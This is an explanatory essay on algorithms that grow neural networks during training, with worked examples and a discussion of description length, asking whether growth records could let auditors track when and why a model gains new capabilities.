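# Growing neural networks step by step, and whether it would let auditors track new capabilities

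## What the proposal is and what it assumes

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers using examples. Developers nearly always decide how big the network will be before training starts. A smaller line of research, now more than thirty years old, starts with a small network and adds neurons or layers during training when a test indicates that the network is too small. The proposal is to use this technique for a new purpose, tracking how a model gains abilities. If a developer recorded the reason for every addition, an auditor (such as a regulator or outside evaluator) might be able to tell from the log when and why a model gained a new ability.

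### Ordinary training

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. Most of them are weights, each of which is the strength of one connection between two neurons, the simple units that do the arithmetic. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 neurons has a million weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts, gives the example of an image network whose first layers might detect edges and whose deeper layers might detect faces.

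Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A language model, for instance, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). If it gives the correct token a probability of one in four, its loss on that token is two bits; at one in two, the loss is one bit. After each batch of examples, the training algorithm works out which way to nudge each parameter to lower the loss, then nudges them all together. Developers hold back some examples as validation data, such as ten thousand sentences for a translation model, to check the model on material it did not train on. They also save checkpoints, which are copies of all the parameters at one moment, perhaps every thousand training steps.

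Because all the weights change together, each neuron has to adapt to inputs from other neurons that are still changing. Fahlman and Lebiere called this the "moving target problem" in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, an early paper on growing networks, and argued that it slowed learning. Changing all the weights together also makes it hard to tell afterwards which part of a network took on which job, or when.

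Developers find out what a model can do by testing it, mostly after training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) object in *Position* that much AI research treats models as fixed artefacts without examining why a behaviour developed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and test results from before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

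A network's capacity is the range of functions it can represent, which depends on its neurons, layers and parameters. Fahlman and Lebiere's main test problem consists of 194 points on two interlocking spirals. A network with no neurons between input and output can only draw a straight boundary, so it lacks the capacity to tell the spirals apart however long it trains. A capability is a kind of task the model can do, measured by a stated test with a stated level of effort to draw it out, such as getting 80% of three-digit additions right when the prompt contains five worked examples. The effort has to be stated because the same model may do much worse without the examples. A network can have a lot of capacity but almost no capabilities if it has a hundred layers and hasn't been trained.

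### Growing a network

The Growing Wiki, an online survey of the field, describes the difference between ordinary training and growing in terms of the architecture A (the arrangement of layers and neurons), the parameters θ and the loss L. Ordinary training fixes A and looks for the θ that makes L(A, θ) small. Ideally one would search over A and θ jointly, but a full search means training many architectures again and again, which often takes too much compute to be practical. Growing approximates this joint search with less compute. The algorithm trains θ for a few steps with A fixed, then applies an operator that turns (A, θ) into a slightly larger pair (A′, θ′), and repeats.

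Each enlargement of the network is a growth step. In *Growing Transformers*, Bochkov (2025) took a language model from 4 layers to 8, then 12, then 16, in three growth steps. The growth rule is the procedure that determines when to grow, where, by how much and with what starting weights. Some networks can also grow by adding whole sub-networks in parallel. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Adding a sixty-fifth expert to a model that has 64 is a growth step.

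A growth step can be a function-preserving addition, meaning that it leaves the network's outputs exactly as they were. Suppose a neuron joins a layer with arbitrary input weights and an output weight of zero. The network multiplies the new neuron's output by zero, so at first it gives the same answers as before. Mitchell, Menzenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Expanding Neural Networks*, explain why the neuron does not stay useless. How much training changes the output weight depends on the neuron's activity, which is generally not zero, so the next training step moves that weight, and the input weights can then learn as well.

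This property is convenient for an auditor because tests run just before and just after the addition must give the same results, so any new capability has to come from the training that follows. Not all growing methods have this property. When Bochkov stacks new layers on a model, the loss jumps each time and then recovers.

### The argument and its five assumptions

Under the proposal, a developer grows a model by a rule that adds capacity only when the model needs more, and keeps a growth record. Each entry in the record covers one growth step and gives the addition, the reason for it and its measured effect. An auditor with the record would then know when to test (after each entry), what to test for (whatever the reason suggests) and which part of the network to examine. It would also follow that the auditor could test less between entries, which would be the most valuable benefit because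 nobody can run every possible test on every checkpoint.

It all depends on five assumptions:

1. A growth rule can detect a real shortage of capacity.
2. The reason it records is informative about what the model will learn.
3. The new capability settles in the new part of the network.
4. Important capabilities do not arise without a growth step.
5. Growing a model costs no more than training it at full size.

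A rule for growing a network has to detect when the network is too small. A network that is too small may stop improving, but so may one whose weights are adjusted by the wrong amount at each step, one that has learned all it can from the data, or one that has not trained for long enough. The rule has to tell these cases apart, yet five of the eleven algorithms in a table in The Growing Wiki's *When to grow?* simply follow a predefined schedule. A fair test would use tasks for which researchers already know the size needed. They would start some networks below that size and some above it, and check whether the rule enlarges only the ones that are too small.

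To pass, a rule must at least be able to reject an addition. *Neuron-Level Architecture Growth* (2026), a study of networks that decode brain-wave recordings, uses such a rule. Its algorithm tests each proposed neuron at various strengths on batches that were not used to design it, and discards the neuron if the best strength is zero. A network can go through all 39 growth opportunities in a run and finish at its starting width. When there are few batches, however, the algorithm tests the neuron on the same data used to design it, which makes the check much weaker.

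Even when the network is correctly judged to be too small, an auditor may not learn much from that about what comes next. The recorded reason for growth is usually a number. *ROOTS* (2026), for example, estimates from the training gradients how much each block's existing channels (groups of neurons that share weights) contribute, and uses that estimate to place new channels within a computing budget. An auditor could conclude that more capacity in a given block would probably lower the loss, but not whether the model was about to improve at French or at chemistry. Under a fixed schedule, the recorded reason is only that training had reached a scheduled step.

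A forecasting experiment could show how informative such reasons are. One group of forecasters would see the growth record, another only the loss curve and the amount of training so far, and both would predict which test scores will rise before the next checkpoint. The growth record may help only to a limited extent, because part of any record will be due to chance in the particular run. Fahlman and Lebiere ran their algorithm 100 times on the two-spirals problem, with the same task and rule each time, and ended with anywhere from 12 to 19 added neurons.

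Ablation, or switching off part of a network to see what it contributed, can test whether a new capability is stored in the new part. If the assumption holds, switching off the addition should remove the new capability and spare the older ones, and switching off an older part of the same size should not have that effect. Some designs try to ensure this result by freezing older weights. Fahlman and Lebiere froze each neuron's input weights when they added it, and Bochkov froze the trained layers, so that only the newest layers and the output stage could change. Anything such a model learns after a growth step must be stored in the parts that can still change.

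That does not fully support the assumption, because new layers work on what the old layers supply, so a capability can depend on both, and the output stage keeps changing too. Bochkov also notes that freezing can make a model increasingly rigid. To counter this, the longer of the two experiments alternated growth with phases that adjusted every layer through add-on weights (a technique known as LoRA). Once every layer has been adjusted, there is no longer any guarantee about where new learning sits.

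The assumption that important capabilities wait for a growth step is the easiest to refute, since one clear counterexample is enough. Researchers could look for one by frequently testing networks of constant size during training, and by testing growing networks between their growth steps. Early evidence counts against the assumption. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which induction heads, internal components that continue a pattern from earlier in a text, form abruptly during training. They also cite a finding that a smooth overall loss curve can hide sudden gains in particular skills, which show up only when the loss is split by type of example. And the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent progress increasingly to further training of an existing base model and to extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data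 and computing in the first round of training. A defender of the proposal could make the weaker claim that growth steps accompany a useful share of new capabilities, but then auditors could no longer assume that a period without growth steps had produced no important ones.

Testing the assumption about the trade-offs of growing a network requires training the same final architecture on the same data both ways, with equally careful tuning. Bochkov ran a similar comparison with 9-layer models, but trained each model only once and did not tune the two methods separately. The grown model reached a perplexity of 4.12, against 3.71 for the same design trained all at once. Perplexity is the effective number of tokens over which a model spreads its prediction, so lower is better, and the gap is about 0.15 bits per token. Growing the model reduced the number of parameters in training at any one time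 from 180.5 million to 105 million. *ROOTS* reports a similar but milder trade-off. One run produces networks of several sizes and takes no longer, or not much longer, than a standard training run, but the grown network remains slightly less accurate than the same architecture trained from scratch.

If growing a network turns out to be more expensive, the growth record would be just as informative, but fewer developers would produce one voluntarily. A regulator who wanted these records would have to require them.

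### Where the idea comes from

The Growing Wiki gives two commonly cited motives for growing networks, which are reducing the computing needed for training and finding a model "just large enough" for its task. Fahlman and Lebiere wanted faster training. Their algorithm solved the two-spirals problem in about 1,700 passes through the data on average, compared with 20,000 for standard training of a fixed network, and users didn't have to guess the network's size in advance. Mitchell and colleagues object that even a small change to a network's size typically means starting training again. Bochkov is concerned with computer memory. Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, enlarge a trained model so that it can learn a specialised task without losing what it knew. Auditing is not a motive in any of this work.

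The hope of catching a capability as it arrives comes from developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's internal structure forms during training. Most interpretability research, which looks inside networks to explain what they do, examines finished models. *Developmental Interpretability*, a short statement of the agenda, says the aim is to develop tools for "detecting, locating, interpreting, and preventing the sudden onset of (dangerous) capabilities". *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this approach would move safety work from auditing models after training to governing them during it. Timaeus, the research organisation behind the agenda, has since described its goal more broadly as understanding how training data gives rise to a model's behaviour.

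The agenda rests on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings produce the same function. Its best-known tool is the local learning coefficient, which estimates a model's effective complexity, or very roughly how much of its capacity the current solution uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers can use it to observe transitions during training and to compare two models that have the same training loss. The paper classes developmental interpretability as mainly an effort to explain. A related programme, which it calls interpretability across time, aims to estimate a model's important properties before training is complete, to identify when and why training goes wrong, and to intervene. An auditor with a growth record would have much the same aims.

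The two traditions are in tension because developmental interpretability looks for sudden changes in networks that stay the same size. If it is right to expect them there, important capabilities can appear without a growth step. Growing a network could still help by giving researchers known points in training and known parts of the network to examine.

Few people explicitly advocate the combination. Perhaps the closest proposal is *SoftModel* (Xie, 2026), whose design budgets and audits every structural addition, though its purpose is to keep a continually learning model stable. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) proposes checked and versioned capability upgrades for robots, but it upgrades software modules and doesn't grow a network.

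## How growth algorithms decide when, where and what to add

*GradMax* (Evci, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2022) divides the design of a growth rule into three questions: when to add capacity, where to add it and how to set its starting weights. Mitchell and colleagues compared ten methods, including their own, and found that most settled at least one of these questions by a fixed schedule, by hand or at random, rather than from measurements.

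### Growing when training stalls

The cascade-correlation algorithm of Fahlman and Lebiere begins with a network whose inputs connect directly to its outputs. It then repeats four steps:

1. Train the weights leading into the outputs until the error has stopped falling significantly for a set number of passes through the data.
2. Measure the error on the whole training set, and finish if it is small enough.
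3. Otherwise, create a candidate neuron that receives all the inputs and the signals of every neuron added so far. Leave it disconnected from the outputs for now, and adjust its input weights until its activity tracks the remaining error as closely as possible.
4. Connect the candidate to the outputs, freeze its input weights and go back to step 1.

The measure of how well a candidate tracks the error is a covariance:

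S = Σₒ | Σₚ (Vₚ − V̄)(Eₚₒ − Ēₒ) |

Here Vₚ is the candidate's activity on training example p, Eₚₒ is the error at output o on that example, and V̄ and Ēₒ are averages over all examples. S is large if the candidate tends to be active either where the output is too high or where it is too low. The vertical bars remove the sign, which doesn't matter because an output weight of the opposite sign can cancel the error either way. The algorithm trains a pool of candidates (eight for the two-spirals problem) from different random starting weights and installs the one with the highest S.

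One round can be worked out by hand. The task is "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the output here is a weighted sum plus a constant, and each candidate is either on (1) or off (0). Candidate A is on whenever the first input is 1, and candidate B is on only when both inputs are 1.

| Inputs | Target | Output before | Error | Candidate A | Candidate B | Output after |
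|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without extra neurons, the network minimizes its squared error by outputting 0.5 every time. Its average error is then zero. Candidate A has an average activity of 0.5, so its four products are −0.25, +0.25, −0.25 and +0.25, and S is 0. Candidate B has an average activity of 0.25, so its products are −0.125, +0.125, +0.125 and +0.375, and S is 0.5. The algorithm therefore installs B. Retraining then sets the output weights to 1 for each input and −2 for B, which eliminates the error. Fahlman and Lebiere ran the same task five times with smoother neurons, and each run also needed one added neuron.

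This algorithm adds neurons when training stalls, which can happen for reasons other than a lack of capacity. Even a mislabelled example could lead to new neurons, because the algorithm checks the error on the training set and keeps adding neurons until that error is acceptable or the operator gives up.

Liu, Wu and Wang (2019), in *Splitting Steepest Descent for Growing Neural Architectures*, also wait for training to stall, but they then calculate whether splitting a neuron would help. The split replaces the neuron with two near-copies, each at half strength. If the neuron has weights θ, the copies have weights θ + εv and θ − εv, where v is a direction and ε is a small distance. When ε is zero, the split leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Moving the copies apart changes their average output if the neuron's response is curved.

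Suppose a neuron has the bell-shaped response exp(−(x − θ)²/2), centred at θ = 0, and the data are two points, x = −1.2 and x = 1.2, both with a target of 1. The neuron outputs 0.49 at each point, and the average loss (half the squared error) is 0.132. Shifting the whole neuron 0.3 to the right lowers the loss at one point but raises it more at the other, so the average rises to 0.142. Ordinary training is therefore stuck. Splitting the neuron and moving one copy 0.3 to each side lowers the average loss to 0.127.

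To find such cases without trying every split, Liu and colleagues compute a "splitting matrix" for each neuron:

M(θ) = E[ Φ′(σ(θ, x)) ∇²σ(θ, x) ]

The neuron's output is σ(θ, x), Φ′ is the rate at which the loss rises with that output, ∇²σ is the curvature of the output as the weights change, and E is the average over the data. A split along a direction v of length 1 changes the loss by about ε²vᵀMv/2. An eigenvector of M is a direction that M only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The best direction for a split is the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue, λ. Splitting along it changes the loss by about ε²λ/2, so a small split helps only if λ is negative. In the bell-shaped example, M is a single number, −0.11, so the predicted change in loss is −0.005, close to the result of the direct calculation.

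Liu and colleagues prove that, for very small moves, splitting a neuron into more than two copies brings no extra gain. They also explain that a split isn't worth the added size while ordinary training still works, because an ordinary training step lowers the loss in proportion to ε and a split only in proportion to ε². Once training stalls, the algorithm ranks all the neurons by λ and splits those with the lowest values, up to a maximum number and only where λ is below a preset negative threshold. It can rank neurons across different layers because, to this order of accuracy, the gains from separate splits add up.

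A negative eigenvalue is better evidence than a stall alone because it identifies an addition that would lower the loss. But a split may still help when no eigenvalue is negative. *Steepest Descent Neural Architecture Optimization* (2020) allows copies with negative weights in the average, which reverses the effect of curvature, so splits can also lower the loss when λ is positive. The method runs out of useful splits only when every eigenvalue is zero. A log entry that no split would help therefore applies only to the splits the algorithm considers.

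### Choosing the starting weights

GradMax, by Evci and colleagues, uses a schedule to decide when and where to add neurons, and focuses on choosing their starting weights. It sets a new neuron's input weights to zero, so the neuron outputs zero and the network's outputs do not change. It then chooses the output weights that make the gradient on the input weights as large as possible. The gradient describes how the loss changes with the weights, and for a smooth loss, the guaranteed improvement from one well-sized training step grows with the square of the gradient's length.

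Let h be the activity of the layer below the new neuron and δ the gradient of the loss with respect to the signals arriving at the layer above. The method averages their products over the data to get the matrix G = E[δhᵀ]. If the neuron's response has a slope of 1 at zero, the gradient on its input weights is uᵀG, where u is the vector of its output weights. The method maximises the length of uᵀG while keeping the length of u fixed. To do this, u should point along the strongest direction of G, which singular value decomposition gives directly by breaking the matrix into independent directions with a strength for each.

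Suppose G has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the output weights u must have length 1. Setting u to (0, 1) gives a gradient of length 1, an even mixture, (0.71, 0.71), gives 2.24, and the strongest direction, (1, 0), gives 3. To add several neurons at once, the method also uses the next strongest directions. Computing G over all the data takes a lot of computation, so Evci and colleagues suggest using a large batch instead.

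They point out that the strengths could also be used to decide when and where to grow, for example by adding neurons only when the largest strength passes a threshold, but they leave this to future work. In one of their tests, the network learns to imitate another network with ten hidden neurons. It starts with five and gains one every 200 training steps until it has ten. The experimenters planned those additions because they already knew the right size, so a log of the strengths would show how each neuron started out but not why it was needed.

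A large gradient can also be misleading. Mitchell and colleagues note that a copy of a parameter with a large gradient would have the same large gradient, even though it adds nothing the original could not do. A rule based only on gradient size could keep adding copies without limit.

### Measuring what the network cannot express

Verbockhaven, Rudkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Growing Tiny Networks*, address this redundancy in a method called TINY. Ordinary training already calculates, for each example, the change in a layer's activity that would lower the loss fastest. But the layer uses the same weights for every example, so usually no adjustment of the weights can produce all the desired changes together. The "lack of expressivity" of a layer is the shortfall that remains after the best possible adjustment:

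Ψ = min over δθ of (1/n) Σᵢ ‖ v(xᵢ, δθ) − v*(xᵢ) ‖²

For each of n examples, v*(xᵢ) is the desired change and v(xᵢ, δθ) is the change that a small weight adjustment δθ would produce.

Suppose a layer has one neuron with one adjustable weight, and the previous layer sends it the same signal, 1, for two examples. The loss would fall fastest if the neuron's activity rose by 1 on the first example and fell by 0.5 on the second, but adjusting the weight changes both activities by the same amount. The best compromise is +0.25, which misses each desired change by 0.75, so Ψ is 0.75², or 0.5625. The desired changes have an average squared size of 0.625, so by this measure 90% of the desired change is beyond what adjusting the weight can achieve.

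A new neuron in the previous layer that was active only on the first example would remove the shortfall. Verbockhaven and colleagues find the most useful new neurons by solving a quadratic problem, which can be done efficiently, and also calculate how much of the shortfall the additions would remove. This gain would be more informative in a growth record than the shortfall. If the two examples were identical inputs with conflicting labels, Ψ would still be 0.5625, but the gain would be zero because no new neuron could respond differently to them.

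Most networks have some shortfall on most batches of data, so a positive Ψ doesn't by itself show that a network needs to grow. The method would need a threshold for Ψ to decide when to grow, but the Growing Wiki lists TINY among the methods that grow on a predefined schedule. *Beyond Neuron Addition*, another page of the same survey, describes an extension that uses the shortfall to decide where to grow in networks with arbitrary connections between layers. The extension finds the part with the largest shortfall and considers only additions that affect that part.

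Self-Expanding Neural Networks, by Mitchell and colleagues, uses a closely related measurement to decide when to grow the network as well. Its "natural expansion score" is η = gᵀF⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and F, the Fisher matrix, measures how strongly changes in the parameters affect the outputs. They show that η equals the average squared size of the part of the desired change in outputs that the network *can* produce. If the one-neuron layer above is the output layer, η is 0.25², or 0.0625, and the shortfall of 0.5625 is the rest of the 0.625 total. Adding the neuron that separates the two examples would raise η to 0.625, a tenfold increase.

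The algorithm proposes many additions, with various starting weights, and picks the one that raises η most. It accepts that addition if the increase exceeds both a set fraction τ of the current score and an absolute minimum α. Without the absolute minimum, the algorithm could accept trivial additions late in training, when the current score is close to zero and almost any increase is large by comparison. The algorithm repeats this until no proposal qualifies.

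Because η cannot exceed the total size λ of the desired change, there is a limit to how many additions can pass in one round:

number of additions < 1 + (ln λ − ln α) / ln(1 + τ)

If each addition must at least double the score (τ = 1) and α is a thousandth of λ, the limit is ten additions per round. This would keep an auditor from receiving too many entries at once, though it does not limit the number of rounds in a training run.

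This method has perhaps the most complete justification for its timing of any covered here, but its decisions depend on more than the task. It can remove neurons as well as add them. In one image classification test, Mitchell and colleagues repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, between 0.0003 and 0.00000003. Most of the network settled into a stable size, but two layers grew and shrank in time with the learning rate, even though the data and task stayed the same. An auditor who read those changes as signs of new demands on the network would have been mistaken.

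Calculating η exactly is also impractical for a large network, so the algorithm approximates F by treating each layer separately. It also uses a lower bound on the increase in η, which takes less compute.

*Where to grow* (Wang, Mille and Hidane, 2026) uses a simpler signal, the typical size of the gradient on each layer's activity, and compares it with the average for the two neighbouring layers. A layer that exceeds this average by more than 5% gains neurons, with more added when the difference is larger. Growth starts when validation accuracy, averaged over three passes through the data, is less than 0.3% better than the average over the previous three. The calculation adds almost no computation because ordinary training already produces the gradients. The method is based on the observation, which Wang and colleagues do not prove, that layers with too little capacity tend to have unusually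 large gradients.

### Choosing where to insert a layer

Adding a layer is harder than adding a neuron because all the existing signals have to pass through it or around it. Mitchell and colleagues handle the simplest case by replacing a weight matrix W with two matrices, Q followed by WQ⁻¹, and placing between them new neurons whose response is initially a straight line. The product of the two matrices is W, so the outputs stay the same until training bends the new neurons' response. The algorithm adds the layer where it would increase η the most, as it does with new neurons.

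In *An optimal control approach for neural network architecture adaptation*, Krishnanunni, Scott and Bui-Thanh (2026) borrow a technique from engineering simulations, which divide an object into a mesh and refine the mesh where the estimated error is largest. They work with residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the signal it receives. If such a network had infinitely many layers, its weights could vary smoothly with depth. A real network stores weights at only a few depths, and in their design it fills in the values between them with straight lines. This approximation is poor where the ideal weights would curve sharply.

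They derive a bound on the resulting difference in loss, which they divide into one contribution for each interval between layers. For the weights in an interval of length h, the contribution is approximately

½ × h × (h²/8 × c) × s

where c is the estimated curvature of the weights as depth increases and s is the sensitivity of the loss to the weights in that interval. A similar term covers the biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs. If h is 1, c is 0.8 and s is 5, the contribution is 0.25. A new layer in the middle divides the interval in two. If c and s stay the same, each half contributes 0.03, and the total falls to 0.06.

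The algorithm trains a small network, freezes its input and output layers, and calculates the contribution of each interval. It inserts a layer in the middle of the worst interval, using the average of the two neighbouring layers' weights as the starting weights, and then retrains. The starting weights lie on the straight line the network was already using, so the outputs hardly change at first. It repeats this cycle until the validation loss gets worse or the network reaches a maximum depth. Finally, it unfreezes the input and output layers for more training.

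The calculated number is less certain than the word "bound" suggests. The full bound includes a remainder that the algorithm does not calculate, and the algorithm estimates the curvature from the few layers that exist. The proof assumes that the weights have reached a local minimum of the training loss, where no small change to them would reduce it. But the algorithm keeps whichever weights did best on validation data, and Krishnanunni and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate would be less accurate if those were far from such a minimum. The comparison is also with an ideal network of the same width, so even a perfect estimate would not reveal that the layers have too few neurons.

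### Schedules and stopping rules

According to *When to stop?*, also part of The Growing Wiki, most growing methods follow a preset schedule, so they have no way of determining when to stop. Growth ends when the network reaches a size that someone chose in advance.

The Growing Wiki reports that adding layers at regular intervals works better than adding them when validation accuracy levels off, and that waiting for the network to converge fully harms performance. Suggested explanations are that fully trained weights are a poor starting point for a larger network, and that layers added late get too little training. If either is right, developers face a conflict between performance and a clear record of why they added each layer, because the best time to add one comes before the stall that would justify it.

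The conflict may not be general, because much of the evidence comes from adding layers to residual networks, which have unusual properties. The survey says it is unclear how many of the findings apply elsewhere. Some measured triggers also do not wait for convergence. FraGrow, for example, uses the gap between training and validation accuracy to control the speed of growth, and the survey reports that it performs well on a wide range of datasets.

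Some growth algorithms have stopping rules, and an auditor would learn different things from different rules. Cascade-correlation stops when training error is acceptably low, and splitting stops when no eigenvalue is below the threshold. AutoGrow, which adds layers, permanently stops growing a block of the network once an addition fails to improve performance. Wang and colleagues stop all growth if validation accuracy has improved by less than 0.05 since the previous growth step. Self-Expanding Neural Networks have no final stop, but tend to settle at a size where additions and removals balance.

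*When to stop?* notes that none of the stopping methods it covers identifies a desired trade-off between performance and complexity. AutoGrow's rule, for instance, checks whether an addition improves performance, but a huge addition could bring only a tiny improvement. To justify an addition, a developer would need to express the benefit and the extra size in the same units.

### Reasons that concern loss and location

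The examples above are enough to write a sample log entry for each method:

| Method | Possible entry in a growth record |
|---|---|
| Cascade-correlation | The error stalled above the target. Added neuron 1, which had the highest covariance with the remaining error (0.5). |
| Splitting steepest descent | Training stalled. Split neuron 12 in layer 2, which had the lowest eigenvalue (−0.11). |
| GradMax | Scheduled growth at step 200. Added one neuron to layer 2, with a starting gradient of length 3. |
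| TINY | Scheduled growth at step 500. Layer 3 cannot express 90% of the desired change. Added one neuron to layer 2, which removes the shortfall. |
| Self-Expanding Neural Networks | A new neuron in layer 2 raises the expansion score from 0.06 to 0.63, and the rule requires at least a doubling. |
| Error-bound layer insertion | The interval between layers 4 and 5 has the largest estimated error (0.25). Inserted a layer there. |

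Each entry gives a location and a number related to the loss, but not a capability. More detailed entries of the same kind would not identify capabilities either, because the methods combine gradients and activities from many examples into one score, and different tasks can produce the same score.

The exclusive-or network shows that two opposite tasks can produce the same log entry. Suppose the targets are reversed, so that the output should be 1 when the two inputs are equal. All the errors change sign, but the covariance score ignores the sign. Candidate A still scores 0 and candidate B still scores 0.5, so the algorithm installs the same neuron and the log entry is identical, even though the network learns to give the opposite answer for every input.

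In very simple problems, where an algorithm adds a neuron can reveal something about what the neuron represents. Mitchell and colleagues trained a network to fit a curve with a single input, and plotted the score of a possible new neuron at each position along the curve. The algorithm added neurons near data points that the network was visibly getting wrong. Liu and colleagues applied splitting to a network in which each neuron corresponds to an image of a handwritten digit, and the neurons that split first tended to have blurry, ambiguous images. Both cases require a person to see what a neuron represents, which is rarely possible in a large network.

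Some rules do record a named reason for growth. Progressive networks, one of the methods in Mitchell and colleagues' comparison, grow whenever a new task begins. But a person names the task, and the network grows even if it could have learned the task without growing.

A developer could make the measured reasons more informative by dividing them by type of data. TINY's shortfall is an average over examples, so it splits exactly into parts for chemistry texts, French texts and so on. If chemistry made up a tenth of the data but half of the shortfall, an auditor would have a reason to run chemistry tests after the growth step. The breakdown would still only cover how well the model predicts chemistry texts, so the auditor would need a test to find out whether an improvement came from learning to spell compounds or learning to plan a synthesis.

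### What the theory can establish

The strongest results concern small changes to a network at one moment in training. The splitting theorem identifies the best small split with positive weights. When Liu and colleagues split neurons in two small networks, lower eigenvalues went with larger falls in loss, as the theorem predicts. In the digit network, this was still true after retraining. *Neuron addition problem*, the survey's page on theory, also credits TINY with a guarantee that the overall process converges.

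The theory is much less able to show whether a network is too small. Capacity depends on what the network could do with any weights, but these scores depend only on weights close to the current ones. In the TINY case, the earlier neuron sends the same signal for both examples, though it might separate them with very different input weights. If the neuron is on a flat part of its response curve, small changes to those weights have no effect, so the calculated shortfall is 90% even when the calculation includes those changes. Adding a neuron might be a sensible way to restart training, but it would be false to log that the network lacked capacity.

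A growth algorithm can also miss a neuron that would have been useful. *Neuron addition problem* notes that finding the best weights for new neurons is generally NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Practical algorithms compare a limited set of candidates or solve a simplified version of the problem, so they may find nothing worth adding even when a useful neuron exists.

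The calculations also don't predict what a new neuron will end up doing. Cascade-correlation comes closest, because it freezes the neuron's input weights, which keeps the neuron responding to the same patterns for the rest of training. But neurons added later can still use its signal for other purposes. In the other five methods, the new weights and many of the old ones keep changing together after the growth step. The recorded reason for adding a neuron applies when it is added, and the neuron may have a quite different role by the time an auditor examines the model.

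## Description length as a test of whether added capacity is justified

To decide whether an addition to a network is worthwhile, a developer has to weigh the fall in the loss against the rise in the number of parameters. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, measures both in bits. Under this principle, the best model of a dataset is the one with the shortest combined description of the model and the data. Enlarging a network is justified if it shortens that total.

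### Two-part codes

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, present the principle as a communication problem. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same 1,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, but only Alice has the labels. Sending Bob the labels takes 1,000 bits, one per photograph. Alice could instead describe a model to Bob, and then send the labels in a code based on the model's predictions. The length of this two-part code is

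L(M) + L(D|M)

where L(M) is the number of bits that describe the model M, and L(D|M) is the number that describe the data D to someone who already has the model. If the model gives the correct label a probability of p, that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is also the model's loss on the example. L(D|M) is therefore the total loss on the dataset.

Suppose Alice's model takes 200 bits to describe, always gives the label it predicts a probability of 90%, and is right about 900 of the photographs. The labels it predicts correctly take 0.15 bits each and the other 100 take 3.32 bits each, or 469 bits in all. Adding the 200 bits for the model brings the total to 669, a saving of 331. A model that listed every label would have no loss on these photographs, but the list would take 1,000 bits, so it would save nothing.

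A large saving is strong evidence of a real regularity because short messages are scarce. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 labels, but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ messages shorter than 990 bits. Any code Alice and Bob agree on can therefore shorten fewer than one in a thousand of these sequences by more than ten bits. If they chose the code before looking at the labels, a saving of 331 bits is practically impossible by luck.

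Accuracy on the training data does not show whether added capacity is justified, since an ordinary network can memorise random labels perfectly. When Blier and Ollivier instead trained a network to minimise total description length, it learned nothing from random labels, and the description was as long as it would have been with no model.

### The cost of a parameter

By the standard count, describing a parameter takes ½ log₂ n bits, where n is the number of examples. The data typically determine a parameter only to within a distance proportional to 1/√n, so there is no point in describing it more precisely. The number of values worth distinguishing therefore grows in proportion to √n, and specifying one of them takes log₂ √n = ½ log₂ n bits, plus a constant that the standard count leaves out.

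With 1,000 examples, each parameter takes about 5 bits to describe. A neuron with 12 parameters (ten input weights, a bias and an output weight) takes about 60 bits, so adding it shortens the total description only if it lowers the average loss by more than 0.06 bits per example. If the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.42 bits, the encoded data shrink by 80 bits and the total falls by 20. If the loss falls only to 0.46, the data shrink by 40 bits and the total rises by 20.

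| Added parameters | Training examples | Cost per parameter | Total cost | Saving needed per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,000 | 5.0 bits | 60 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 12 | 1,000,000 | 10.0 bits | 120 bits | 0.00012 bits |
| 1 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 19.9 bits | 19.9 billion bits | 0.02 bits |

The same neuron is much easier to justify with a million examples, because the bits needed to describe its parameters grow with the logarithm of the number of examples, while any saving per example is multiplied by that number. For a language model trained on a trillion tokens, a billion extra parameters would need to save about 0.02 bits per token to be justified.

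The growth algorithm in Kristiansen and Gonzalvo's *EnergyNet* (2017) trains a candidate layer and keeps it only if the combined description length of the data and network falls. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it produced a network with 1,764 neurons that got 98.7% right, while the best conventional network they found had 3,584 neurons and got 98.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it produced one with 358 neurons that got 58.6%, against 60.2% with 1,280 neurons. But they measured the network's complexity by a theoretical limit on how well it could fit random noise, rather than in bits, so the balance between complexity and fit still depended on an arbitrary scale. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) goes further and makes total description length the training objective.

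### Why the count fails for deep networks

Blier and Ollivier cite a network with about 270,000 parameters that gets 98.4% of MNIST's test digits right. By the standard count, its description length is about 2.1 million bits. Sending all 60,000 training labels with no model takes only 199,000 bits, so by that count using no network would be better.

The count assumes that every setting of the parameters produces a different function, which is not true of neural networks. If a new neuron has an output weight of zero, its other 11 parameters can have any values without changing the network's outputs, so using 5 bits to describe each one makes no sense. Deep networks have a lot of this kind of redundancy, much of it harder to spot.

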